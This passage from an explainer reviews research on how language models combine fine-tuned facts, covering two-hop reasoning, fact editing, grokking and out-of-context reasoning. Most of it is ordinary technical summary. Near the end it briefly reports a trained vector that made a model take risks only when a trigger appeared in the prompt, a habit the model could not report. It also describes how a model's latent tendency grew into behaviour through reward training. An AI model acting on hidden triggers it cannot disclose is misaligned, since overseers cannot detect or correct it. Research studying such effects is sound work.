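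To find out where a model uses the bridge, Shi took prompts such as "the head of state of the country of citizenship of" this person and replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with one from the unaltered model, recorded as it read the country's name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan." In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement helped in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Over two models, it raised accuracy from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent. Naming the country outright did somewhat better on these chains, at 22–34 per cent. Shi concludes that the model starts to use the bridge in the early to middle layers to get from the country to its head of state, and a further test showed that it continues to do so until layer 24.

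The next measurement compared the hidden state at the bridge with the state of the original model when it reads "Japan". The measure is

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the state at the bridge and e is the state to match. Identical states give 0, and a state made up entirely of zeros gives 1. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the typical distance was 0.70 before the change and 0.79 after fine-tuning. Training had made the model say "Japan" without bringing the bridge any closer to Japan at the layers that look up the head of state. In 62 per cent of the questions, the bridge still resembled the old country more than the new one.

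To test whether correcting the wrong bridge is enough, Shi patched the state for Japan into the bridge of the fine-tuned models and changed nothing else. With the questions in cloze form, where the model completes a sentence, this raised the scores of plain fine-tuning and the other baseline methods on Qwen2.5 from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 0.20. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it shows that the fine-tuned models still had the knowledge about Japan and the means of using it.

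### Training the bridge directly

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds the distance to the training objective:

loss = ordinary next-word loss + 3 × (distance at the bridge + drift of neighbours).

The ordinary part trains the model on the new sentence and its paraphrases. The distance is small when the model's state after reading "the country of citizenship of" this person is close to the original model's state after reading "Japan". The last part keeps three other people's countries unchanged, so that the model does not start treating everyone as Japanese. None of the training text contains a two-hop question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

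| Method | Two-hop questions right | Facts of the same type kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE, which adds practice questions | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The 71 and 54 per cent are generous because a model gets credit for a right answer in either of two question formats. With the cloze format alone, the figures are 63 and 51 per cent. A stricter count, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, gives 50 and 35 per cent. The advantage over the model's own knowledge holds under all three ways of scoring, and it also appears in the two other models and in Qwen2.5-14B. But LEGIBLE damages a third of the neighbouring facts that the model knew before.

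Shi also tried two other targets, keeping the rest of the objective the same. Accuracy across the three models was 22 to 23 per cent when the bridge had to match the direction that makes the model say "Japan", and 25 to 27 per cent when it had to match the raw input vector for the word. Balesni and colleagues' extra training signals were of these two kinds, which may be why they failed. On their test with invented people and real things, Shi's method raised Llama's score from 17 to 49 per cent. The highest score that Llama's knowledge of the real things allowed was 67 per cent.

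Training a model again on plain statements of facts it already knows can make it worse at reasoning with them. Shi trained Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew, then tested it on questions that used these facts as their first step. Accuracy fell from 75 to 57 per cent with plain fine-tuning, but rose to 89 per cent with LEGIBLE on the same text.

The evidence is good for the case it covers, but that case is narrow and other groups have yet to check the result. The target state comes from how the original model processes a name it knows well. A model that has never seen the name Andoria has no such state to copy, and Shi did not test chains of two invented facts, on which Balesni's models scored at chance. LEGIBLE also trains the model on more than a sentence. Although the phrases and target states come from the model itself, the added part of the objective specifies what the hidden state at the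 bridge should become. Training on a plain sentence provides no such target.

### Does combining facts take practice?

Other researchers argue that a model must practise combining facts before it can do so. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on a random network of 2,000 things, with 20 facts about each, or 40,000 in all. The models saw every fact. For 95 per cent of the facts, they also saw two-hop combinations, about 7 for each fact. The remaining 5 per cent appeared only on their own.

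After about 14,000 steps, the models had fitted the training data but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations of facts they had practised combining. The researchers kept training for around fifty times as long, and accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100 per cent. Generalisation that comes long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking. For facts that had never appeared in a combination, accuracy stayed at zero through two million steps.

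Differences in storage may explain the delay. A model that memorises everything has to store the 38,000 practised facts plus about 274,000 combinations of them. A model that composes needs one copy of each fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, or at most 80,000 entries. Training penalises large weights, so it slowly moves the model towards composing, which needs less storage. Memorising takes more storage when there are more combinations per fact, and with 18 per fact the model learnt to compose almost as soon as it had fitted the data.

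The same explanation covers the failure. By patching hidden states, Wang and colleagues found that the lower five layers worked out the bridge and the upper three used it to find the answer. The upper layers held a fact only if training had used it as the second step of a combination. Facts that appeared only on their own were stored in the lower layers, so the second step couldn't use them. The model did generalise to facts it hadn't practised combining when the task was to compare two things, which allows both look-ups to happen in parallel.

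*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to the same design could eventually use an unpractised fact as the first step if the second step was practised. They never learned to use an unpractised fact as the second step, even when the first was practised. In the running example, a model with plenty of practice at questions that go through Japan can learn to answer them about a new Japanese citizen, but it can't answer questions that rely on a fact about Japan it has only seen alone.

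Zhang and colleagues used patching to see what changed as the models improved. Early in training, the hidden state for a bridge entity depended on the fact that had led to it. Later, they could move the state from one fact into a question that reached the same entity through another, and the answer stayed the same. Accuracy on the two kinds of question rose as the states became interchangeable. The unpractised second step failed for a different reason. When a model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word, so the upper layers get no training in looking the fact up.

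### Does every fact need its own practice?

The networks in these experiments are small and their "facts" are strings of symbols, so a test in ordinary sentences is useful. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports one that used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy in addition to the usual facts. One group of these people also appeared in statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The second group appeared only in their own biographies. The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch, then fine-tuned them on two-hop questions about part of the first group. They tested the models on the rest of the first group and on the second group.

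| Combined statements in the original training | Two-hop accuracy, people who appeared in them | Two-hop accuracy, people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| With the friend's name left out | 54% | 1% |
| With the friend's name given | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% |

Accuracy for people who did not appear in combined statements stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the training data that Karmim and colleagues tried. In several versions the models forgot some of the single facts about these people, but even models that recalled 97 per cent of those facts could not combine them. Statements that gave the friend's name did not help on their own, perhaps because the model then never had to work out the name. The models failed three-hop questions about everyone, including people who appeared in combined statements.

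The 76 per cent figure may overstate how well the models learnt to compose facts. Their original training included combined statements about the people in that column, so they may have recalled some answers rather than worked them out. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learnt associations for particular people instead of a general procedure, and conclude that a model can compose facts about something only after training on composed contexts that include it.

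That conclusion is probably too strong. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) returned to the symbolic task with a smaller network of 200 things. They also showed the model each single fact with a meaningless placeholder that moved the fact to the position of the second step in a two-hop question. They added no new combinations, but accuracy on combinations of facts that had never appeared in one rose from close to zero to the same level as on practised facts.

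The researchers removed parts of the training data to see which mattered. When the practised facts did not also appear in the new format, the model again failed to compose the unpractised ones. When only some of the unpractised facts appeared in that format, the model composed only some of them. When training contained no two-hop examples, it could not compose any facts. In this small setting, a model needs practice at combining facts, but not with every fact, as long as training puts each one where the second step can use it. Nobody knows what the equivalent of the placeholder would be in ordinary prose.

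An identity bridge, the trick that helped with the reversal curse, may make two-hop practice unnecessary. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch could answer new two-hop questions if their data also mapped each bridge entity to itself. It is doubtful that these models take two steps, because the training may favour a direct link from the subject to the answer. Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on their more complex task without any two-hop examples and found no composition.

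### How well do current models do?

All these results concern facts that researchers added or controlled. Facts that large models learnt in their original training are a useful baseline. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. One of its two benchmarks consists of questions built from chains of real facts in Wikidata, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. A chain was used only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. For comparison, the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, so that the model could not answer from memory.

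For the models whose Wikidata results they report by name, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, the difference is large:

| Facts in the chain | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | Not stated separately |
| 4 or more | Falls steeply; the best model gets 81% at 4 and 29% at 6 | At most 12% |

Even 37 to 64 per cent may overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata links the start directly to the end, but the models may still have read texts that mention both.

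Combining facts can be hard for a model even when they are all in the prompt. In the other benchmark, the prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The same models could name a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. This is harder than following one chain because the model has to rule out direct neighbours. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with biographies, reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The test question required two facts about birth years, and seven short sentences contained all the information. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 per cent. The ability to combine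 facts in a prompt therefore seems to develop with scale and data rather than come with the architecture.

For the strongest closed models, the evidence is informal. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handmade prompts that tell the model to answer immediately. According to OpenAI's interface, neither model used any reasoning tokens in its 540 runs. One group of prompts describes a capital city, some more directly than others. The model must identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number.

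| How the prompt leads to the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It names Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, for the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, for Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The tester estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. The figures in the table are rough, because the prompts are among those the tester found most instructive and each was run only 20 or 50 times. But handmade chains this odd are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. It would be wrong to conclude from the smaller models that language models in general can't combine stored facts silently.

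Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture …* (2026), the model reuses some of its layers, although OpenAI's chief scientist says the company limited this reuse. Zhang and colleagues found that a small model that passes its hidden states through the same layers twice can use unpractised facts in the second step. A fact in the lower layers is available again on the second pass, so the model doesn't need another copy higher up. But Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. The test also used facts that both models had learnt in their original training, so it doesn't show whether Astra could combine a newly taught fact with others.

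### Do the accounts conflict?

Shi writes that the model's reasoning is intact and that only the way the new fact is written into the model is wrong. Wang, Karmim and their colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of practice. Sorting the experiments by which of the two facts was new resolves much of the disagreement.

| What is new to the model | Two-hop accuracy without written steps | Source |
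|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 37–64% | Detkov and colleagues |
| The fact that leads to a familiar bridge | 11–38% after plain fine-tuning, 41–78% with LEGIBLE | Balesni and colleagues, Shi |
| The fact that leads on from the bridge | Near chance in small models, if that fact never served as a second step | Zhang and colleagues |
| Both facts | Chance, unless training links them or prepares the model to do so | Balesni and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Karmim and colleagues |

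The "intact reasoning" in Shi's experiments concerns countries, companies and people that the original training text mentions constantly. A model has had many chances to learn to get from Japan to its head of state, capital or currency. The models trained from scratch failed on facts with no such history, so both accounts can be true. To answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to turn the description into an internal state that its later layers can use, and those layers have to hold the other fact. Plain fine-tuning often fails to meet the first requirement even when the bridge entity is familiar, and it may fail to meet both when the new fact is about something unfamiliar.

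In Shi's data, plain fine-tuning scored 81 to 89 per cent when the changed fact came last in the chain, but the model may simply have become too ready to say the word it had just been trained to say. That word was the right answer to those questions, and the same training had changed more than half of the neighbouring facts of the same type. The high scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the row about facts that lead on from the bridge. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights in the early layers and disturbs neighbouring facts much less, scored only 2 to 12 per cent when the changed fact was about an unnamed bridge, as one would expect if the later layers lacked a copy of the fact.

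Shi and Zhang disagree about whether practice at combining facts helps when only the fact leading to the bridge is new. In Shi's tests, CaKE's practice questions made no clear difference. In Zhang's small models, long training on combinations of other facts was enough for the new fact to compose, without any set target for the hidden state at the bridge. The amount and kind of training may explain the difference, since Shi fine-tuned a small adapter for 40 passes over a handful of texts, while Zhang trained whole models for a long time on a closed world. Both found that composition worked when the model represented the bridge in the same way however it had reached it, though Shi imposed that match and in Zhang's models it emerged from training.

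These results give a fairly definite prediction for the Andoria example. Suppose a model of ordinary design has learnt from isolated sentences that Ilsa Marn is the president of Andoria and that Copperton is its capital. It should be able to name the capital of Marn's country if it can write "Andoria" first, but otherwise it should do little better than guessing. If Marn were the president of Japan instead, the model would sometimes answer "Tokyo" without writing the country first, though less often than for a president it had read about throughout its training.

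## Do stated facts change what a model says about other matters?

A two-hop question has one right answer, so testing with it can miss a weaker influence. A model that has learnt that Copperton is the capital of Andoria might become slightly more likely to place an Andorian minister there, even if it still names another city most of the time. This would be a small example of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt. The two-hop failures show that such reasoning is unreliable, but several experiments have found it. Some effects were only a few percentage points, while at the other extreme a model named a city that its training data described only through a list of distances.

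### A forecast for November

Meinke and Evans combined general statements with examples that suggested the opposite, in one task about medical advice and another about the weather. For the weather task, they had GPT-4 write 300 short reports, each of which named a month and began with "Sunny" or "Rainy". The chance of rain rose steadily from 20 per cent in January towards 80 per cent in December, but they left out all the reports for November and December. In their place, they added sentences saying that one of these months was almost always sunny and the other almost always rainy. They worded each claim in 200 ways, half asserting the weather and half denying its opposite ("Almost no days in November were rainy"), so that each month's name appeared about equally often with "sunny" and "rainy".

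Meinke and Evans fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on this mixture and asked it to continue "Weather report from November:". A model trained on the reports alone predicted November weather somewhere between that of a wet October and a dry January. As in the medical task, they compared the two models' log-odds, this time of sun against rain, and counted a shift in the stated direction as positive. They repeated this with the yearly trend reversed and with the two months swapped, which gave 40 measurements from 20 training runs.

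The average shift was 0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.51. If a model would otherwise have given rain a probability of 20 per cent, a shift of this size takes it to 26 per cent:

log(0.20 / 0.80) + 0.34 = −1.39 + 0.34 = −1.05 = log(0.26 / 0.74).

The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats two measurements from the same model as independent. The effect is still real, but it is very small given 200 sentences saying that it rained nearly every day.

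In one variant, the statements had no detectable effect. Even years were mostly sunny and odd years mostly rainy, and the models extended this pattern to years they had not seen. Statements about particular years then changed the forecast by −0.01, with a margin of 0.22 either way, across only four runs. In the medical task, statements had an effect even though the models had learnt very firmly to refuse, which is evidence against the idea that a statement only matters where the examples leave the model unsure.

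### Is it only matching words?

The balanced wording makes it unlikely that the model simply learnt to say "rainy" after "November". Meinke and Evans ran stricter checks on a third task, in which models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the examples, 80 per cent of European teachers were men and 80 per cent of African teachers were women, or the reverse. According to the statements, nearly all teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were of the sex that was less common among teachers on its continent, or nearly all were of the more common sex. The table gives the average shift in log-odds.

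| Version of the test | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and question both name the country | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| The question names the capital city instead | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| The statements name only large cities, the question names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| The statements use "men" and "women", the profiles "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |

Matching the exact words cannot explain the results in the lower three rows. Looser association still could, since any language model represents "women" and "female" similarly. But to apply a claim about Italy to a teacher from Rome, the model has to draw on something it had already learned about Rome, which is part of what it means to use a fact.

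The effect grew surprisingly little with model size. Across four GPT-3 models, from about 330 million to 175 billion parameters, the shifts were 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52. When the training data also contained true statements about the countries in the examples, the shifts were 0.61, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64, which is hardly a trend. The effect is not always negligible, since the shift of 1.46 for Llama 2 would raise a probability from 20 to 52 per cent. But the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 shifted less than the smaller one, and the GPT-3 and Llama models were trained differently.

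### From a description to a behaviour

A user would rarely notice a shift from 20 to 26 per cent. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) looked for a visible change in behaviour. They made up seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question in English for the model to answer as that chatbot would.

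When trained on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 did the right task at most 6 per cent of the time. The untrained model scored 2 per cent, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the marking. With 300 different wordings, the score was 17 per cent. Models could recall the same descriptions far better than they could act on them, and with enough data even the smallest model got top marks for recall.

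Unlike the effect on the teacher profiles, the ability to act on a description clearly improved with model size, in both GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models. For this comparison, the training text also included examples of three other chatbots at work. Part of the improvement doesn't come from stored facts, because larger models also do these tasks better when the description is in the prompt.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to Pangolin only as the assistant made by Latent, an invented company. The fact that Latent had released Pangolin appeared in a separate set of documents. The best average score was 9 per cent. For one wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The sentences about German shared no keyword with that prompt, so the models must have combined the two facts.

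Berglund and colleagues also found a case where a weak tendency grew into a strong one. They took LLaMA-7B models that had learnt the descriptions and trained them further by trial and error on film reviews, with the reward

reward = positive tone (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German.

The prompt did not mention German. After 500 steps, the models wrote in German 88 per cent of the time and received an average reward of 9.16. Control models, whose training had left out the sentences about Pangolin, never learned to get the bonus and stayed at about 0.95. Training by reward can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally. The description apparently made German replies just common enough for the reward to reinforce them, so a shift too small to matter in ordinary use can determine what a model learns in later training.

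Another experiment tested whether the source of a description matters. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of these the training text also showed which account was right. When one outlet was right three times out of four, the model gave that outlet's account of the remaining 20 chatbots 92 per cent of the time. The experiment only required the model to repeat a description, not act on it.

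### From a behaviour to a name

Another kind of inference, which philosophers call abduction, goes from evidence to an explanation. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which replies only with a wrong "yes" or "no"; and Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the three descriptions, and asked it to give its name and describe its behavior.

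GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time with no earlier replies, and at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more replies in German. It failed with the other two names, and it named Axolotl less often after replies full of vowels than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. One success in six is weak evidence, and it came with the name GPT-4o already favoured.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues tested whether training on a description makes the behaviour easier to learn. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50 per cent after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. If the first model had inferred that it was being trained to be Axolotl, it should have identified itself as Axolotl more often as training went on.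 The name became more frequent up to the second round, but then less frequent, and from the sixth round on it was rarer than at the start. The earlier training on descriptions had also made the model's replies shorter, and the comparison model had not been trained on descriptions of other chatbots, so something other than the content of the descriptions may explain the faster learning.

### A city known only by its distances

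In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these places and known cities. A typical fact was that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the relabelled one, so that no single fact would reveal which city a label stood for, and added noise so that the figures would not match any the model had memorised.

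The hidden city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance is usually enough to tell which point is right. The model learnt only to predict distances, from about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and never practised this calculation in words.

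When asked which city the label stood for, the ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave a probability of 57 per cent to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries, which requires linking the city to its cuisine. Their distance predictions were off by 283 kilometres on average for faraway cities but were worse for cities closer than 2,000 kilometres, although a model that fully treated the label as Paris should have predicted those distances well too. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on.

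The models could also infer things about subjects other than places. Some learnt simple functions from pairs of numbers and could then write down the rule, or work out the input from the output, although they had only seen the opposite order. The team suggests that the reversal curse does not apply here because the model can already invert simple arithmetic, so it does not need to reverse an arbitrary link between two new names. Others learnt from single coin flips whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, and the team could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by the probabilities they assigned to the two answers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both.

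With up to 200 of the same distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing, GPT-3.5 could not identify the city. Models normally use facts in their prompts better than facts in their weights. The team takes this reversal as a sign that the model works out the city during training, rather than recalling and combining the distances when asked. That seems right, although the tasks were chosen to highlight learning from training, and a stronger model that could reason in writing would surely do better with the distances in its prompt.

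The hidden city was Paris, and GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so training only had to connect a new label to that information. Unlike Paris, Copperton was new to the model. A list of distances to Copperton could at best give its location, and the model would still have no information about its food, river or history.

### What stores a fact and what reads it

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose a mechanism for such inferences. In their example, a model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and is then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They propose that three groups of components produce the answer, each with a different role. A component is an attention head or a feed-forward block at one layer and one word position.

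- Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Here they turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo".
- Upstream components read the prompt and pass on a representation of John Doe that calls up the stored fact.
- Downstream components take "Tokyo" and turn it into "Japanese". They could do this before anyone mentioned John Doe.

Each group has its own test. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer. The informative score of a component C is

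R(original model with only C's weights replaced by the fine-tuned ones) − R(original model).

A high score means the change in this one component already helps the model reach "Japanese". A component counts as downstream if its old weights produce a more useful output once earlier layers carry the new fact. It counts as upstream if removing its output does more damage when later layers have the new weights than when they have the old ones.

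In OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, the changes that helped the model use the new fact about John Doe's home were in the early and middle layers, at the words of his name. When the fact was "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and the question was about the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, the helpful changes were in the late layers, at the last word of the prompt. Feng and colleagues confirmed this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right conclusion on a fixed list of answers, where 0 is the top.

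| Layers that could not change | "John Doe lives in Tokyo", asked for the language | "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", asked by way of the temple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All, so no training | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the trained fact perfectly. Two models can therefore recall the same fact equally well but differ completely in what they can infer from it, depending on which layers training stored it in. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in many layers at once, which helps because the training sentence doesn't indicate which questions will come later. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reaches a similar conclusion by moving selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. A model can pick up a new fact while it processes the name, or recall it at the last word before the answer,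 and sometimes it needs both.

The ranks look much better than most of the two-hop scores for new facts, but the measure is more lenient, since the model only has to rank the right language above the others on the list. Feng and colleagues also chose learning rates at which the inference worked most reliably, and it often failed at others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), from October, separates "active" facts, which support further inference, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. It reports that linear readability before fine-tuning predicts the difference better than recall does.

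### Why the order of training should matter

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model builds the downstream components when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. Suppose it has stored that a certain person lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying that she speaks Japanese. It can memorise the second sentence separately, or it can learn to get "Japanese" from the "Tokyo" already in its weights. Training reinforces both approaches, and the second produces components that also work for other people. If the sentence about Japanese comes first, the model has no stored fact to draw on and can only memorise the sentence.

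If this is right, a model that sees all the consequences before the facts should learn every sentence but be unable to draw the same kind of conclusion about anyone new.

To test it with a rule that no model could have met before, the team assigned animals to cities at random, say the tiger to Tokyo, and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7b on both kinds of sentence about one set of people, with the facts ("dax") first, the consequences ("wug") first, or the two mixed. Then they taught each model only the "dax" sentences about new people and tested it on the "wug" ones. All three models had learnt their training sentences, but the models that had seen the facts first or mixed drew the new conclusions far better than the one that had seen the consequences first. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models of similar size showed the same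 effect.

Another test tried to move the machinery from one model to another. Feng and colleagues took the change in weights from the second half of facts-first training, when the model learnt the consequences, and added it to a copy that had learnt different cities for the same people:

grafted weights = weights after the altered facts + (weights after facts and consequences − weights after facts alone).

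If the added part contains a general step from city to animal, the grafted model should name the animals that fit the altered cities. The average rank of these animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the team instead added the change from training on the consequences alone, the average rank was 8.38. The graft also carried over some of the original animals (rank 3.30), so the model had partly memorised the sentences.

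The prediction mostly held. The model that saw the consequences first still improved a little on new people, and Feng and colleagues say some other mechanism must be at work. They tested the idea by further training pretrained models on small sets of invented sentences. In ordinary pretraining, facts and consequences are mixed together and repeated many times, so the order would rarely be as bad as in the experiment. The theory implies that a model can infer that Andoria's embassies are in Copperton because it earlier read about embassies in capitals it already knew. It also implies that the model could not infer a kind of consequence it had never read about after learning the relevant facts.

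### Can one added vector explain it?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, argue that much of this has a simple mechanism. They studied how fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter changes Gemma 3 12B. One of their tasks came from earlier work in which a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented situations later described itself as a risk-taker, although no training text described it that way.

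The researchers put the adapter in a single layer and recorded the vectors it added to the model's hidden state at 40 word positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. These vectors nearly always lay along one line, whatever the text was about, so the adapter was in effect adding a vector that pointed the same way everywhere. When the researchers trained such a vector directly, without the adapter, the models generalised at least as well as with it. For a model trained to be cautious, the words that the vector favoured included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

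This simpler explanation is convincing for the risk task. Training pushes the model towards a general idea of risk, which affects both its choices and how it describes itself. The model doesn't infer from its choices that it is risk-seeking.

The account also covers Treutlein's hidden cities and functions, but in a weaker form. There Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the words of the label, such as "City 12345", so it works much like a definition of that label. The training procedure tried out directions until the distances came out right, so the model need not have reasoned about circles on a globe. But the model did use its existing knowledge of the city to answer the questions about food and countries. The vector had little in common with the difference "London minus City 12345", and new training runs produced quite different vectors that also worked, which nobody has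 explained.

Wang and colleagues did not test the statements about weather and teachers or the descriptions of chatbots, and a single constant vector explains those results poorly. In the weather task, the same model learnt that one month was sunny and the other rainy, but a constant vector favouring rain would have shifted both forecasts towards rain. The same problem arises with the seven chatbots, which each had a different behaviour. Giving each name its own vector would avoid the problem, but it would mean that the model stores a separate fact about each name, which is what Feng's informative components do. The argument is not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues also found a constant vector that made a model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. However, that model could not report that it had a trigger, so its training had produced a conditional habit without out-of-context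 reasoning about it.

### The same mechanism for true and false conclusions

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, accept that models draw conclusions from new facts but doubt that this depends much on whether the conclusions make sense. They trained five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about invented people. The training text included one fact about each person, such as living in Paris, and a second fact about a fifth of them, such as speaking French. They then tested whether the model would supply the second fact for the rest. In some versions the link between the two facts was realistic, and in others it was arbitrary, such as a link between living in a certain place and programming in Java.

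| Link between the two statements | Average rank of the expected answer, range over five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00–0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19–4.55 |
| Place and programming language | 0.15–3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17–1.28 |

The list has ten answers, five for each kind of statement. Ranks start at 0, so guessing among all ten would give an average rank of 4.5, and guessing among only the five of the right kind would give 2. By comparison, the models learnt the real languages almost perfectly and the link between sport and music fairly well, but one model learnt nothing about the wrong languages. Existing knowledge clearly helps or hinders learning. Still, most of the models learnt most of the arbitrary links, from as few as four people per link.

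Huang and colleagues trace this to the same preference for a small nuclear norm that explains the identity bridge. Suppose the model has learnt that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. Writing 1 for each learnt statement gives a two-by-two table with a gap at "Raul codes in Java". The norm is smallest if the gap also holds a 1, so the model concludes that Raul codes in Java. This depends on the transformer having two separately trained matrices that multiply to give the table. With a single merged matrix, training favours a small sum of squares, which is 3 with a 0 in the gap and 4 with a 1, so the gap stays at 0. In their experiments, a one-layer transformer with separate matrices learnt to draw these conclusions, and one with a merged matrix did not. The arithmetic doesn't represent why the two statements go together, so it is the same for French and for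 Java.

"Hallucination" is a slightly unfair word for the result. If every Parisian whose programming language appears in the training data uses Java, predicting Java for the next one is ordinary induction from a small sample. The model gives too little weight to the fact that where people live has little to do with which programming language they use, though the weaker scores for arbitrary links suggest that it gives this some weight.

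This account fits the results of Feng and colleagues best, because "dax" and "wug" have exactly this kind of arbitrary link. It does not explain why the order of training mattered, because in the theory success depends only on the share of people for whom the training data included both statements. It also explains little about the hidden cities, where no training example paired a label with a country or a food, or about the statements on the weather, where other training examples supported the opposite conclusion. But it limits what any of these successes can prove, because a model trained on text about four residents of Copperton who all speak Andorian and keep bees may well predict that a fifth does both.

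## Does it matter how the fact is worded and how varied the text is?

Andoria and Copperton come from an experiment on this question. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) made up 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal, such as the lion for Copperton. They then fine-tuned open models on one of two kinds of text about these 40 facts.

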